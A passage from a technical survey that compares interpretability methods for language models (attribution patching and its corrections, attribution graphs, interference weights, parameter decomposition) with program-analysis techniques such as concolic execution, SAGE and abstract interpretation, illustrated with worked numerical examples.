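Hanna and colleagues tested EAP-IG on six tasks with GPT-2 small. The EAP-IG circuits reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as those from EAP, though circuits based on real patching were sometimes better.

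*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) makes a broader comparison, covering 14 combinations of model and task. It measures the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The error of attribution patching ranged from 7 to 69 percent. For four of these combinations, the table compares attribution patching with two corrections based on second derivatives and with integrated gradients using ten points.

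| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | too slow |

The integrated gradients in this table differ from those in EAP-IG because Zhang and Wang vary the activation of one attention head at a time. This is more accurate but needs separate passes for each head. They estimate that one task on an eight-billion-parameter model would take about 25 days on one GPU.

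### Fixes for saturation

One remedy is to compute the troublesome function exactly and use the gradient only for what comes after it. In the threshold network, we can treat the two units' outputs as the activations to patch. Moving `b` from 15 to 5 changes them from 5 and 4 to 0. Their gradients are 1 and −1, so the estimates are −5 and +4. Both match the results of real patching and add up to the correct change of −1. Kramár and colleagues likewise take neurons' values after the activation function, because the rest of the computation is then closer to linear.

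Kramár and colleagues apply the same idea to attention. Suppose one key has a score of 4 and another has 0, so the first gets 98.2 percent of the weight. If a patch lowers the first score to 0, its weight falls to 50 percent, a drop of about 48 points. The gradient predicts a drop of only 7 points because softmax is nearly flat at the original scores. To correct this, they recompute the attention weights with the patched query or key, then multiply the actual change in the weights by the gradient of the output with respect to those weights. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. It removed many of the errors in their tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters.

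Zhang and Wang instead add the second term of the Taylor expansion, ½ δᵀHδ. They can compute it by differentiating the gradient once more in the direction of the patch, without building the whole matrix H. A single correction works well for small patches but can overshoot, as it did on Pythia-410M. Their multi-step version divides the patch into equal parts and corrects each separately.

The second-order term also shows which first-order estimates may be unreliable. Zhang and Wang divide its size by the size of the first-order estimate, and a result near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. In GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, attribution patching underestimated one duplicate-token head by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th instead of 7th. The ratio for this head was 1.32, above the suggested cutoff of 0.3, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

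This method relies on the function curving smoothly, as it does in most current language models. It wouldn't help with the threshold network, where the second derivative at `b` = 15 is also 0.

Zhang and Wang also found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, and that the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function barely predicts the error. Treating a single function exactly therefore can't remove every error.

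### Fixes for cancellation

A component can affect the score both directly and through later layers. Suppose its direct effect is 10 and its indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10 percent, giving −9.9, the estimated total is only 0.1, and an important component looks negligible.

Kramár and colleagues' remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time. It then adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. Suppose the whole indirect effect in a 12-layer model passes through one layer. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 10, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.1. The result is (10 + 0 + 1) / 11 = 1. The component no longer looks negligible, though the exact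 match with the true total is a coincidence of these numbers.

GradDrop needs one backward pass per layer of the model. Kramár and colleagues recommend it mainly for single pairs of prompts, because averaging over many prompts already reduces this kind of cancellation. Their method, AtP*, combines GradDrop with the recomputed attention weights.

### Checking some of the estimates

Researchers can also patch only the components with the highest gradient scores. This removes false positives but misses components whose scores were wrongly close to zero. Kramár and colleagues therefore patch random groups of the remaining components and calculate a statistical upper limit on the largest effect they might have missed.

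Zhang, Zheng and Wang (October 2026) showed in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that patching some components can improve the estimates for the others. On a single prompt, the estimates for many components err in the same direction. Their method, Guided-AP, patches a small sample of components from across the ranking, takes the median error and adds it to every untested estimate. It uses its remaining patches on the components with the highest scores.

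This reduced the average error on Gemma-2-9B's neurons by 17 to 26 percent compared with using the same computing time to patch only the highest-scoring neurons. On Qwen3-32B, the reduction was 14 to 18 percent, with real patches for only 1 percent of the neurons tested. The sample has to be representative. The error increased in eight of nine tests when the researchers took the median from the highest-scoring components instead.

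Reusing corrections from earlier prompts cut the error in components' average effects by 75 to 79 percent on factual recall but increased it by 52 percent for one model on the indirect-object task.

### Current practice

Many recent studies use EAP-IG. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) uses it to look for the edges that cause exaggerated statements of confidence, and *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) uses it to decide which parts of a model to edit when a fact changes. The software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) includes it alongside EAP and EAP-GP, a newer variant that adapts the path between the two inputs to avoid flat regions.

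In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) used the method to study how four models choose between living and non-living nouns. After "The bridge was inspected by the", for example, "engineer" fits better than "storm", but changing "inspected" to "flooded" reverses the preference. They scored all the edges on 500 pairs of sentences and looked for the smallest circuit that restored at least 85 percent of the difference between the two sentences. Qwen 3 4B needed 1.74 percent of its edges, and the other models needed 7 to 13 percent.

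Punzo and colleagues decided against EAP-GP because it takes about five times as long. They repeated the search on three different samples of sentences and found largely the same edges each time, so the circuits are unlikely to be an accident of one sample. However, an edge with a saturated gradient could get a low score in all three.

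## Analysing a single run: concolic execution and attribution graphs

Concolic execution can find the effect of `b` on `out` that taint tracking misses, because it also records the results of tests. The name combines "concrete" and "symbolic" because the tool runs the program on actual numbers while keeping a formula for every value that depends on the input. Interpretability researchers study single runs with attribution graphs, which show how strongly a model's active features influenced one another on one prompt.

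### Recording a condition and negating it

Suppose the nine-line program runs with `a` = 3, `b` = 15 and `i` = `j` = 0. The tool labels the two inputs A and B.

| Line | Value in this run | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1: `a = in[0]` | 3 | A |
| 2: `b = in[1]` | 15 | B |
| 4: `if b > 10` | true | B > 10 |
| 5: `d = 1` | 1 | 1 |
| 6: `c = 2 * a` | 6 | 2A |
| 8: `e = buf[0]` | 6 | 2A |
| 9: `out = e + d` | 7 | 2A + 1 |

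The path condition consists of all the recorded test results joined by "and". This run has only one, B > 10. Every input that meets the condition takes the same path, so `out` is 2A + 1 for any A and any B above 10.

The tool then negates the condition to B ≤ 10 and gives it to a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas. If the solver returns B = 5, the next run skips line 5 and gives `out` = 2A. The test on line 4 has no other outcomes, so the two runs describe the program completely for `i` = `j` = 0. The analyst now knows that `b` affects the output once B exceeds 10.

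Conditions can also involve values the program has computed. Suppose the caller reports an error whenever `out` is 9. In the first run `out` is 7, so the tool records 2A + 1 ≠ 9. It then negates this condition, keeps B > 10, and solves to get A = 4, an input that triggers the error.

### DART and what it makes concrete

*DART* (Godefroid, Klarlund and Sen, 2005) describes a tool that tests C programs this way. DART starts with random inputs, negates the last condition whose other outcome it hasn't tried, and repeats. One test program controls an air conditioner and fails only if it receives message 3 and then message 0. Two random 32-bit messages have a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of being the right pair, but DART found it in seven runs.

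DART's solver handles only linear formulas, so when a program multiplies two values that both depend on the input, DART replaces the formula for the product with the number from the current run. It does the same when the program reads from an address that depends on the input. If `j` were an input to the nine-line program, DART would record `e` as 6 instead of 2A, and could no longer work out that A = 4 triggers the error. DART keeps a flag to show that its search may be incomplete.

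Using the concrete number can also help a search get past a condition that the solver can't solve. Godefroid (2012) gives the example of a program that fails if `x == hash(y)`, where no solver can work backwards through the hash function. Suppose the tool runs the program with `y` = 5 and observes that the hash is 812. It can then treat the hash as the constant 812, keep `y` at 5 and set `x` to 812, which triggers the failure.

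But the recorded condition, `x` ≠ 812, is reliable only while `y` is 5. If `y` is 6 and `x` is the hash of 6, the input will usually satisfy the condition and still take the other path. DART therefore compares the branches of each new run with the ones it predicted, and restarts with random inputs if they differ.

Godefroid, Klarlund and Sen proved that every error DART reports is real, because the program ran into it. They also proved that if DART stops without reporting an error, it has tried every path and no input causes an error. But DART may never stop, and the number of paths can grow very quickly. In one test on a security protocol, it needed 5 runs to try every path with one message, 85 with two and 6,260 with three. With four messages, it found an attack after 328,459 runs, which took 18 minutes.

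### SAGE and machine code

In *Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing*, Godefroid, Levin and Molnar (2008) applied the idea to Windows programs without using the source code. Their tool, SAGE, logs every machine instruction in a run and builds the formulas from the log afterwards. It treats each byte of the input file as a separate variable.

Processing one log can take a long time, so SAGE is designed to get as many new inputs from it as possible. It negates each condition in turn, keeping the conditions that came before it. In the team's example, a program compares four letters with "b", "a", "d" and "!". A run on "good" fails all four tests, and negating them one at a time gives "bood", "gaod", "godd" and "goo!". Negating only the last condition would produce only "goo!".

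SAGE found a serious flaw in the code that reads animated cursors. Microsoft's extensive random testing had missed it. Only a file with at least two header records triggers the flaw, and the random tests all started from files with one. SAGE also started from a file with one header, and running the program on that file produced 341 conditions. After 7,706 tests and about seven and a half hours, SAGE had turned another record into a second header and crashed the program.

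Bounimova, Godefroid and Molnar (2013), in *Billions and Billions of Constraints*, describe a single run in which a large Office application executed about 1.46 billion instructions while processing a 47-kilobyte file. After discarding repeated conditions and those beyond a set limit, SAGE had 25,958 left to negate. The solver found new inputs for 2,980 of them and showed that the other 22,978 had no solution. SAGE found about a third of the bugs that file fuzzing uncovered during the development of Windows 7, even though teams typically ran it after their other tools.

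SAGE's path conditions are less reliable than those in the nine-line example. SAGE can replace the results of multiplication and bitwise operations with concrete numbers, and it doesn't model reads from addresses that depend on the input. Godefroid and colleagues expected some new inputs to take an unpredicted path, so they designed the search to continue when that happens. This is acceptable for finding bugs, because running the program on each new input shows what it actually does. An analyst who wants to use the path condition as a statement about all inputs has to be more careful.

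### Building an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) sets out the standard way to build an attribution graph. The first step is to replace the model's MLPs with transcoders. The paper uses cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. A feature outputs zero unless its input exceeds a learned threshold. The transcoder is trained to match the MLP outputs with few active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

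The team measured how often a model with all its MLPs replaced chose the same next token as the original. The best result for an 18-layer research model was 50 percent. The test excluded tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with more than 80 percent confidence, so the rate on ordinary text might be higher. The interpretability company Goodfire trained its own transcoders for GPT-2 small and reports 59 percent token accuracy in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*.

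A replacement that differs this often can't explain the original's answers by itself, so the researchers adjust it for each prompt. They add the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoders' output as a constant error term. They also freeze the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values for that prompt. The adjusted model gives exactly the same output as the original, but only because the error terms force it to, and the features may still work differently from the MLPs they replace.

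With these values frozen, everything between the output of one feature and the input of the next is linear. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is:

edge(s → t) = activation of s × w(s → t)

The weight w adds up every route from s to t that runs through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads without passing through another feature. If s has an activation of 4 and w is 0.5, the edge is 2. The edges into a feature, plus a constant bias, add up to the input that is compared with the feature's threshold. Edges can start at features, prompt tokens or error terms. No edges lead into an error term, so a trace that reaches one stops there.

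Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges. To find the important nodes, the researchers take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. The influence along a path is the product of its scaled edges, and the total influence of one node on another is the sum over all paths between them. If the matrix A holds the scaled edges and I is the identity matrix, the totals are:

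B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Suppose an output receives 6 from a feature F, 1 directly from the first token and −1 from an error term. F receives 3 from the first token and 1 from the second. The scaled edges into the output are 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, and those into F are 0.75 and 0.25.

| Source | Direct influence | Influence through F | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.125 | 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 | 0.6875 |
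| Second token | 0 | 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Error term | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |

The tokens account for 87.5 percent of the influence here, and the error term accounts for the rest. Real graphs are often less complete. When the research model completed "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", the tokens accounted for 61 percent. With ordinary transcoders, which write only to their own layer, they accounted for 37 percent.

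The last step is to prune the graph. By default, the researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80 percent of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98 percent of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. They then group similar features by hand, because a model often has several that play nearly the same role on a given prompt.

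Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software that builds these graphs for small public models such as Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The computation might have had two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or it might have relied on a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

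In one path of the attribution graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which promoted "Austin". In another, features for the word "capital" activated others that promoted the names of capitals in general. The model also used a shortcut that didn't go through the Texas features.

To test the graph, the researchers changed features in the original model. They set each group in turn to a negative multiple of its normal activation:

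| Suppressed group | Effect on other features | New output |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas features weaken, while those that promote capitals barely change | other state capitals |
| "capital" | features that promote capitals weaken, while those for Texas barely change | not used as a test here |
| features that promote capitals | features that promote "Austin" weaken | words that aren't capitals |

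The researchers also replaced the Texas features with California features from a version of the prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is the strongest evidence that the answer depended on an intermediate step about the state, because changing only the state changed the answer to that state's capital.

Some of these interventions are weaker tests than they appear. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a test of an edge between two features is almost certain to pass, because they freeze attention and the remaining connection is linear. Effects further downstream, especially on the model's output, are more informative. Ameisen and colleagues also often had to push features well below zero to change an answer, probably because the features capture only part of each mechanism.

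### How often the graphs help

Lindsey and colleagues judge that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and they say that even in these cases the graph captures only a small fraction of what the model does.

Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well a graph predicts the effects of interventions. They removed features one at a time on 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence scores. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the scores are a fairly good guide to which features affect which others. In a separate test, they made the same change in the adjusted replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction. The responses drifted further apart with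 each layer, so an explanation with many steps is less certain than one with few.

Later results are in a similar range. *DifFRACT* (2026) builds attribution graphs for image generators and compares them with the effects of removing single sources. The median rank correlations for three models were 0.69, 0.64 and 0.57.

### The range over which an account holds

Concolic execution and attribution graphs both make a computation easier to follow by fixing what happened on one run. Concolic execution fixes the outcome of each test, and an attribution graph fixes the attention weights, divisors and error terms. Concolic execution also produces a path condition, which describes the other inputs the account covers, and negating part of that condition gives the next input to try. The procedure for attribution graphs produces neither a description of the other inputs covered nor a next input to try.

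The threshold network, d = ReLU(b − 10) − ReLU(b − 11), shows what is missing. Concolic execution works on it if we treat each ReLU as a test. With `b` = 15, both units are active, which gives the conditions b > 10 and b > 11, and `d` is always 1 on this path. `d` is also 1 when `b` is 11, where the second unit outputs zero, so `d` is 1 for every `b` of at least 11. Negating the first condition leads to an input such as `b` = 5, where `d` is 0.

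An attribution graph for the same run has an edge of +5 from the first unit to `d` and one of −4 from the second. These add up to 1, which is correct, but the graph doesn't mark 11 as the limit. Extending the same linear arithmetic to `b` = 5 gives −5 + 6 = 1, but the true value is 0. The influence scores do show that `d` depends on `b`, because they use absolute values and so the two paths can't cancel as they do in the gradient.

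In this small network, a researcher could work out the limit from the activations. The second unit's activation is 4 and changes one for one with `b`, so it reaches zero when `b` falls by 4. Doing the same for a transformer is much harder, because changing the prompt also changes the values that the graph holds fixed.

An exact equivalent of a path condition for an attribution graph would have three parts:

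1. Every active feature stays above its threshold, and every inactive one stays below.
2. The attention weights and normalisation divisors keep their values.
3. The error terms keep their values.

For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the first part alone would require 30 million inequalities at every token position. The second part would rule out almost every other prompt, since attention weights and divisors change continuously. A useful condition has to be looser. For example, it could cover a set of prompts on which the same features lead to the same answer, even if the features' activations differ.

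The virtual weights between features are the same on every prompt. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, observe that if a feature strongly activated another on one prompt, it will therefore probably do so on the next, unless other features counteract it. A researcher can't tell from this which prompts have such counteracting features.

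### Conditions found by experiment

In *WASD*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) searched for activations of transcoder features in Gemma-2-2B that are sufficient for an output. Their method uses an attribution graph to rank the features, then fixes them one at a time and keeps those that make the output more stable when the prompt changes. It stops adding features when the output stays the same on at least 90 percent of the altered prompts, then drops any it doesn't need.

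In a task that classified sentences as positive or negative, fixing an average of 1.53 features preserved the output 91.9 percent of the time. Fixing the three features with the largest contributions in the attribution graph preserved it only 46.4 percent of the time. A feature's contribution on one prompt is evidently a poor guide to whether fixing it will keep the answer the same. The 91.9 percent result is less surprising, because the method that produced it keeps searching until it reaches 90 percent.

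A path condition such as B > 10 describes inputs that a user could supply, whereas these conditions describe activations that Yu and colleagues force inside the model. They set each feature to 6.5 times the highest activation they had recorded for it, a value that perhaps no real prompt would produce. Their result shows how to keep an output fixed, but not which prompts would lead to it naturally.

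Researchers can instead try many prompts and see where a feature keeps its role. Goodfire built a graph of how GPT-2 small completes the end date of a war that began in 1711, then tested the most influential features on about 100 other starting years. One feature contributed only when the starting year was between 1706 and 1714. Another promoted large numbers whatever the starting year, so it favoured 1762 even for a war that began in 1790. The graph for 1711 alone would not have shown this difference.

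This works best on a task small enough to test on every input. Ameisen and colleagues recorded how features in Claude 3.5 Haiku respond to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the size of the answer while another combines the final digits, 6 and 9, to get the answer's final digit, 5. The records show exactly which other sums activate each feature, much as a path condition would.

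Even so, the account didn't predict the result of every intervention. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to itself. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

### Causes that a graph leaves out

Freezing attention can leave the most important step out of an attribution graph. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended and gave it three options, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that marks the tokens after "(B)". It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer, because that computation affected the output by directing attention to option B. Kamath and colleagues later recovered some of this step by splitting attention scores into contributions from pairs of features.

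The same gap affects studies that compare many graphs. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, had Llama-3 8B answer questions using passages from a search system. For each of three question sets, they built graphs for 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers. Correct answers tended to have longer paths in their graphs and to draw on more of the text. Because attention is frozen, such a graph can show that an answer relied on a misleading passage, but not why the model attended to it.

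Error terms can hide even more. In a test by Ameisen and colleagues, the model refused a request for malicious software written in scrambled spelling. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to those words.

A graph also omits inactive features, even when their inactivity is the reason for an answer. In the threshold network with `b` = 5, both units are inactive and no edge leads to `d`, so the graph doesn't explain why `d` is 0. Similarly, a dynamic slice of the program omits the test that skipped line 5.

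Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to respond that it can't answer. When a question mentions a familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, other features suppress them and the model answers. A full explanation of the answer has to include what suppressed these features, but the suppressed features don't appear in the attribution graph. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, "Michael Batkin", which left the features active.

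That comparison worked because the researchers already suspected what to look for. To find such features without a hypothesis, they suggest removing active features one at a time and noting which inactive ones switch on. This would be similar to how SAGE negates one condition at a time. But SAGE's solver returns a file that makes the program take the other branch, while removing a feature doesn't produce a prompt that would have the same effect as the removal.

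## Reading the code or the weights without running them

Static analysis works from the code alone, so its conclusions can cover every input, including ones nobody would think to test, whereas tracing a single run shows what happened on only one. This coverage usually comes with false positives, which are warnings about values or dependences that can't occur.

### Intervals instead of numbers

Many static tools rely on abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. The tool steps through the program much as a processor would, but it gives each variable a description of its possible values instead of one value. A simple description is an interval, which records the lowest and highest value a variable could have. If `b` can be any integer, the nine-line program gives these intervals:

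| Point in the program | `b` | `d` |
|---|---|---|
| After line 3 | any integer | [0, 0] |
| After line 5 | 11 or more | [1, 1] |
| Before line 6, where the routes meet | any integer | [0, 1] |

Where the two routes meet, the tool takes the smallest interval that contains the intervals from both. If `a` is always between 0 and 100 and every cell of `buf` starts at zero, then `c` and `e` are both in [0, 200], so `out` is in [0, 201] whatever the values of `b`, `i` and `j`.

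Intervals also produce false positives. If line 5 set `d` to 2, the merged interval would be [0, 2], which includes 1. A later line that divided by `d` − 1 would trigger a division-by-zero warning, even though `d` could only be 0 or 2.

If a loop keeps adding 1 to `d`, the interval grows to [0, 1], [0, 2], [0, 3] and so on. After a few rounds, the tool replaces the upper end with infinity, which is called widening. This guarantees that the analysis finishes, but it makes the result less precise.

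Static and dynamic analysis therefore tend to fail in opposite ways:

| | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusions cover | every input, if the analysis is sound | the runs observed |
| Typical error | a false dependence | a missed dependence |
| `buf[i]` and `buf[j]` | may be the same cell | the same cell or not, on this run |
| `d`, if every test has `b` = 5 | between 0 and 1 | always 0 |

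Patching, gradients and attribution graphs are dynamic because they start from what a network did on particular inputs. But a network's weights are the same on every input, so an analyst might hope to read them as a static description. Virtual weights seem especially suitable because they give the direct connection between two components for any prompt.

### Connections that serve no purpose

Interference weights make this harder. In the two-unit network, a reader along (1, 0) has a virtual weight of 0.6 to the second unit only because the two units' directions overlap. If q is irrelevant to what the reader computes, that weight is interference.

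Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied networks trained to copy 100 inputs to 100 outputs through only 20 dimensions. Ideally, each input would connect only to its own output. With so few dimensions, the trained networks also had interference weights, which connected inputs to unrelated outputs. In two networks trained from different random starting points, the useful weights were positive in both, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

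In that first experiment, an analyst could separate the useful weights from the interfering ones fairly well by ignoring small weights. The researchers then trained a network on a more complicated function, with 128 inputs and 16 dimensions, and the useful and interfering weights overlapped in size.

Olah and colleagues define a weight as interference if removing it doesn't make the network's predictions worse. They suggest that interference weights may be the main obstacle to analysing a whole model. Avoiding these weights was the original reason for building attribution graphs, which cover one prompt at a time. Testing every weight by removing it is impractical in a large model. The 30 million features that Ameisen and colleagues used for Claude 3.5 Haiku could form hundreds of trillions of pairs.

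### A one-layer model with 331 million virtual weights

Turner, Wu and Batson tried these ideas on a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026). They trained the model without normalisation, so its virtual weights are exact. They replaced the MLP with a transcoder and kept the difference between the two as an error term. Then they wrote out every direct connection among the inputs (4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions), the transcoder's 4,096 features and the 4,096 output scores.

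| Connection | Calculation | Millions of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input to output | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 |
| Input to feature | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 |
| Feature to output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 |
| Input to output through attention | 4 heads × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 |
| Input to feature through attention | 4 heads × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 |
| Query to key | 4 heads × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 |

The total is about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of parameters in the original model.

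The model can finish the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". But an analyst who ranked the direct weights from "IN" to each output by size would first see one that favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

Turner and colleagues score each weight in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. For a weight w that leads directly to an output token, it is:

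effectiveness = ½ × w² × average of [s² × p × (1 − p)]

Here s is how active the weight's source is, and p is the probability the model assigns to the token. For a weight of 2 with s = 1, the score for that prediction is 0.5 if p is 0.5, but only 0.002 if p is 0.001, because other connections have already made the token very unlikely.

Helpfulness is the average increase in loss from removing the weight, measured in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms. With the same weight and p = 0.5, removing it raises the loss by 1.43 nats if the token comes next and lowers it by 0.57 if it doesn't. So the weight helps overall if the token comes next in more than about 28 percent of such cases.

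Neither score can be computed from the weights alone, because s and p depend on the text, so deciding which connections matter requires dynamic analysis even though the connections themselves are static. The team estimated effectiveness over about 537 million tokens. Helpfulness takes little compute for the three types of connection that end at an output but a lot for the other three, so they measured it for a random sample of 7,765 weights, using a billion tokens.

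This dependence on data weakens the conclusion a static reading was supposed to provide, because a weight that has no effect on half a billion tokens of ordinary text could still matter on unusual text. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network. They think it is probably safe to ignore these weights when checking a model's alignment, but say this needs serious scrutiny.

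A weight's size was an unreliable guide to its usefulness. The largest weights were helpful and easy to understand for a feature that responds to Chinese text, but for one that responds to the ends of French and other European words, they led to Arabic characters and had little effect or were harmful. Ranking weights by effectiveness instead of size moved the Arabic characters down the list. In every type of connection, the most effective weights were helpful, and at least ten times as effective as the most effective harmful weight. Moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful.

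Even a helpful weight can be hard to interpret on its own. One feature is active on newlines in blocks of computer code and, more weakly, on some other whitespace. Its largest positive weights come from token positions, but positions also reach the feature through attention, and the two contributions almost cancel. Read alone, those weights would suggest that the feature detects where a token is in the text. Its strongest negative weights come from the other whitespace tokens on which it is sometimes active. The feature gets most of its input through attention to nearby code, and these negative weights make it harder for whitespace other than newlines to activate it.

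Turner and colleagues then removed weights, starting with the least effective. Removing 70 percent raised the loss, initially 3.38 nats, by 0.01, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07. Keeping only 1 percent, roughly as many weights as the original model had parameters, badly damaged the model.

The 15 percent that remain after the larger cut still come to about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of original parameters. In the random sample, 47.6 percent of weights were helpful on average, though some of these results could be chance. The list is shorter under a less strict standard, since the most helpful 2.43 percent of weights, or about 8 million, account for 90 percent of the total helpfulness. This estimate ignores how removing one weight changes the value of others. Turner and colleagues suspect that better scores won't shorten the list much further, and that progress depends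 on finding better units than tokens and features.

### Splitting the weights into parts

Researchers use parameter decomposition to look for better units in the weights themselves. Transcoders approximate a layer with a different kind of function, which makes it hard to connect a feature with the parameters that perform the computation. In May 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced adversarial parameter decomposition, which splits each weight matrix into parts that add up to the original.

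Every part is a rank-one matrix, which reads one direction of its input and writes one direction of its output. Merullo and colleagues also used rank-one pieces to find channels between heads, but they could have no more pieces than the head had dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues allow more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, so that parts can overlap as features do in superposition. A final term holds whatever the parts do not reproduce, and training keeps it small.

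The method then has to determine which parts the model needs for each token. A separate network estimates the causal importance of every part, from 0 (the model doesn't need it) to 1 (the model can't do without it). The researchers test these estimates as follows:

1. Give each part a mask between its causal importance and 1. A part with importance 1 stays fully on, one with importance 0.3 can have any strength from 0.3 to 1, and one with importance 0 can have any strength at all.
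2. Multiply each part by its mask, add the parts together and run the model with the resulting weights.
3. Measure how far the predictions have moved from the original ones, using KL divergence.
4. Adjust the parts and the importance estimates to reduce this divergence, while also pushing the importance values towards zero.

Some of the masks are random. For others, an optimiser searches for the most damaging combination, which is why the method is called adversarial. An additional penalty discourages parts that the model needs on many tokens, so that separate mechanisms don't end up in one part.

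Testing many combinations is stricter than removing all the unimportant parts at once. A third unit, added to the two-unit network, can erase the q that the second unit writes. Removing both the second and third units then leaves the stream at (p, 0), the same as keeping both, so that test alone could make both seem unimportant. But removing only the third unit leaves q in the stream, so the third unit needs an importance of 1. The second can have an importance of 0, because with the third unit present, the stream is the same with or without it.

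The team applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They left out the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into token scores, and split the other 24 into 38,912 parts. Only about 10,000 of these parts had any real use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them per token.

The next table compares versions of the model that omit the leftover term. The last column shows how far through training the original model was when it reached the same loss as each version.

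| Parts in use | Loss (nats) | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The 205 parts capture much of what the model does, but they miss many finer details, since even a small increase in loss corresponds to a lot of training.

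Deliberate attacks did more damage. When the optimiser had 20 steps to find harmful masks, the divergence was 0.83. With 160 steps it reached 25.3, and the team says the decomposition is clearly not robust at that level. They also argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable. Still, the claim that the unimportant parts can be removed in any combination holds only approximately for random combinations and fails for carefully chosen ones, whereas a sound static analysis would need it to hold for all combinations.

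Parameter decomposition had a lower loss than transcoders trained in the usual way, for the same number of active parts. That comparison favours parameter decomposition because it trains on the model's final output, while transcoders normally learn to reproduce each layer. The advantage disappeared when the researchers matched the training goals, although the transcoders did worse on goals they hadn't been trained for.

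Parameter decomposition also avoids the problem of feature splitting, in which larger transcoders often replace one broad feature with several narrow ones, so the units depend partly on the size the researcher chose. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available parts from half to four times the main setting, the number in use stayed about the same.

The parts can span several attention heads. One query part and one key part, both needed on more than 96 percent of tokens, together direct attention to recent tokens. They are strongest in a head that mostly attends to the previous token, but they have the same effect in several other heads. An analyst who treated each head as a unit would find only a fraction of this mechanism in any one head.

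Weights can also show which parts are likely to work together. One query part responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It also responds in phrases like "she is", where the model usually doesn't need it. The weights suggested that this query part interacts most strongly with two key parts, one for "it" and another mainly for "there". On real text, these pairs direct attention from the verb back to "it" or "there", as in "it is" and "there are". The researchers still needed some data, because the weights didn't show whether each part's activation was usually positive or negative.

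### Training a network to be readable

Another option is to train a network so that its weights are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with models that predict Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

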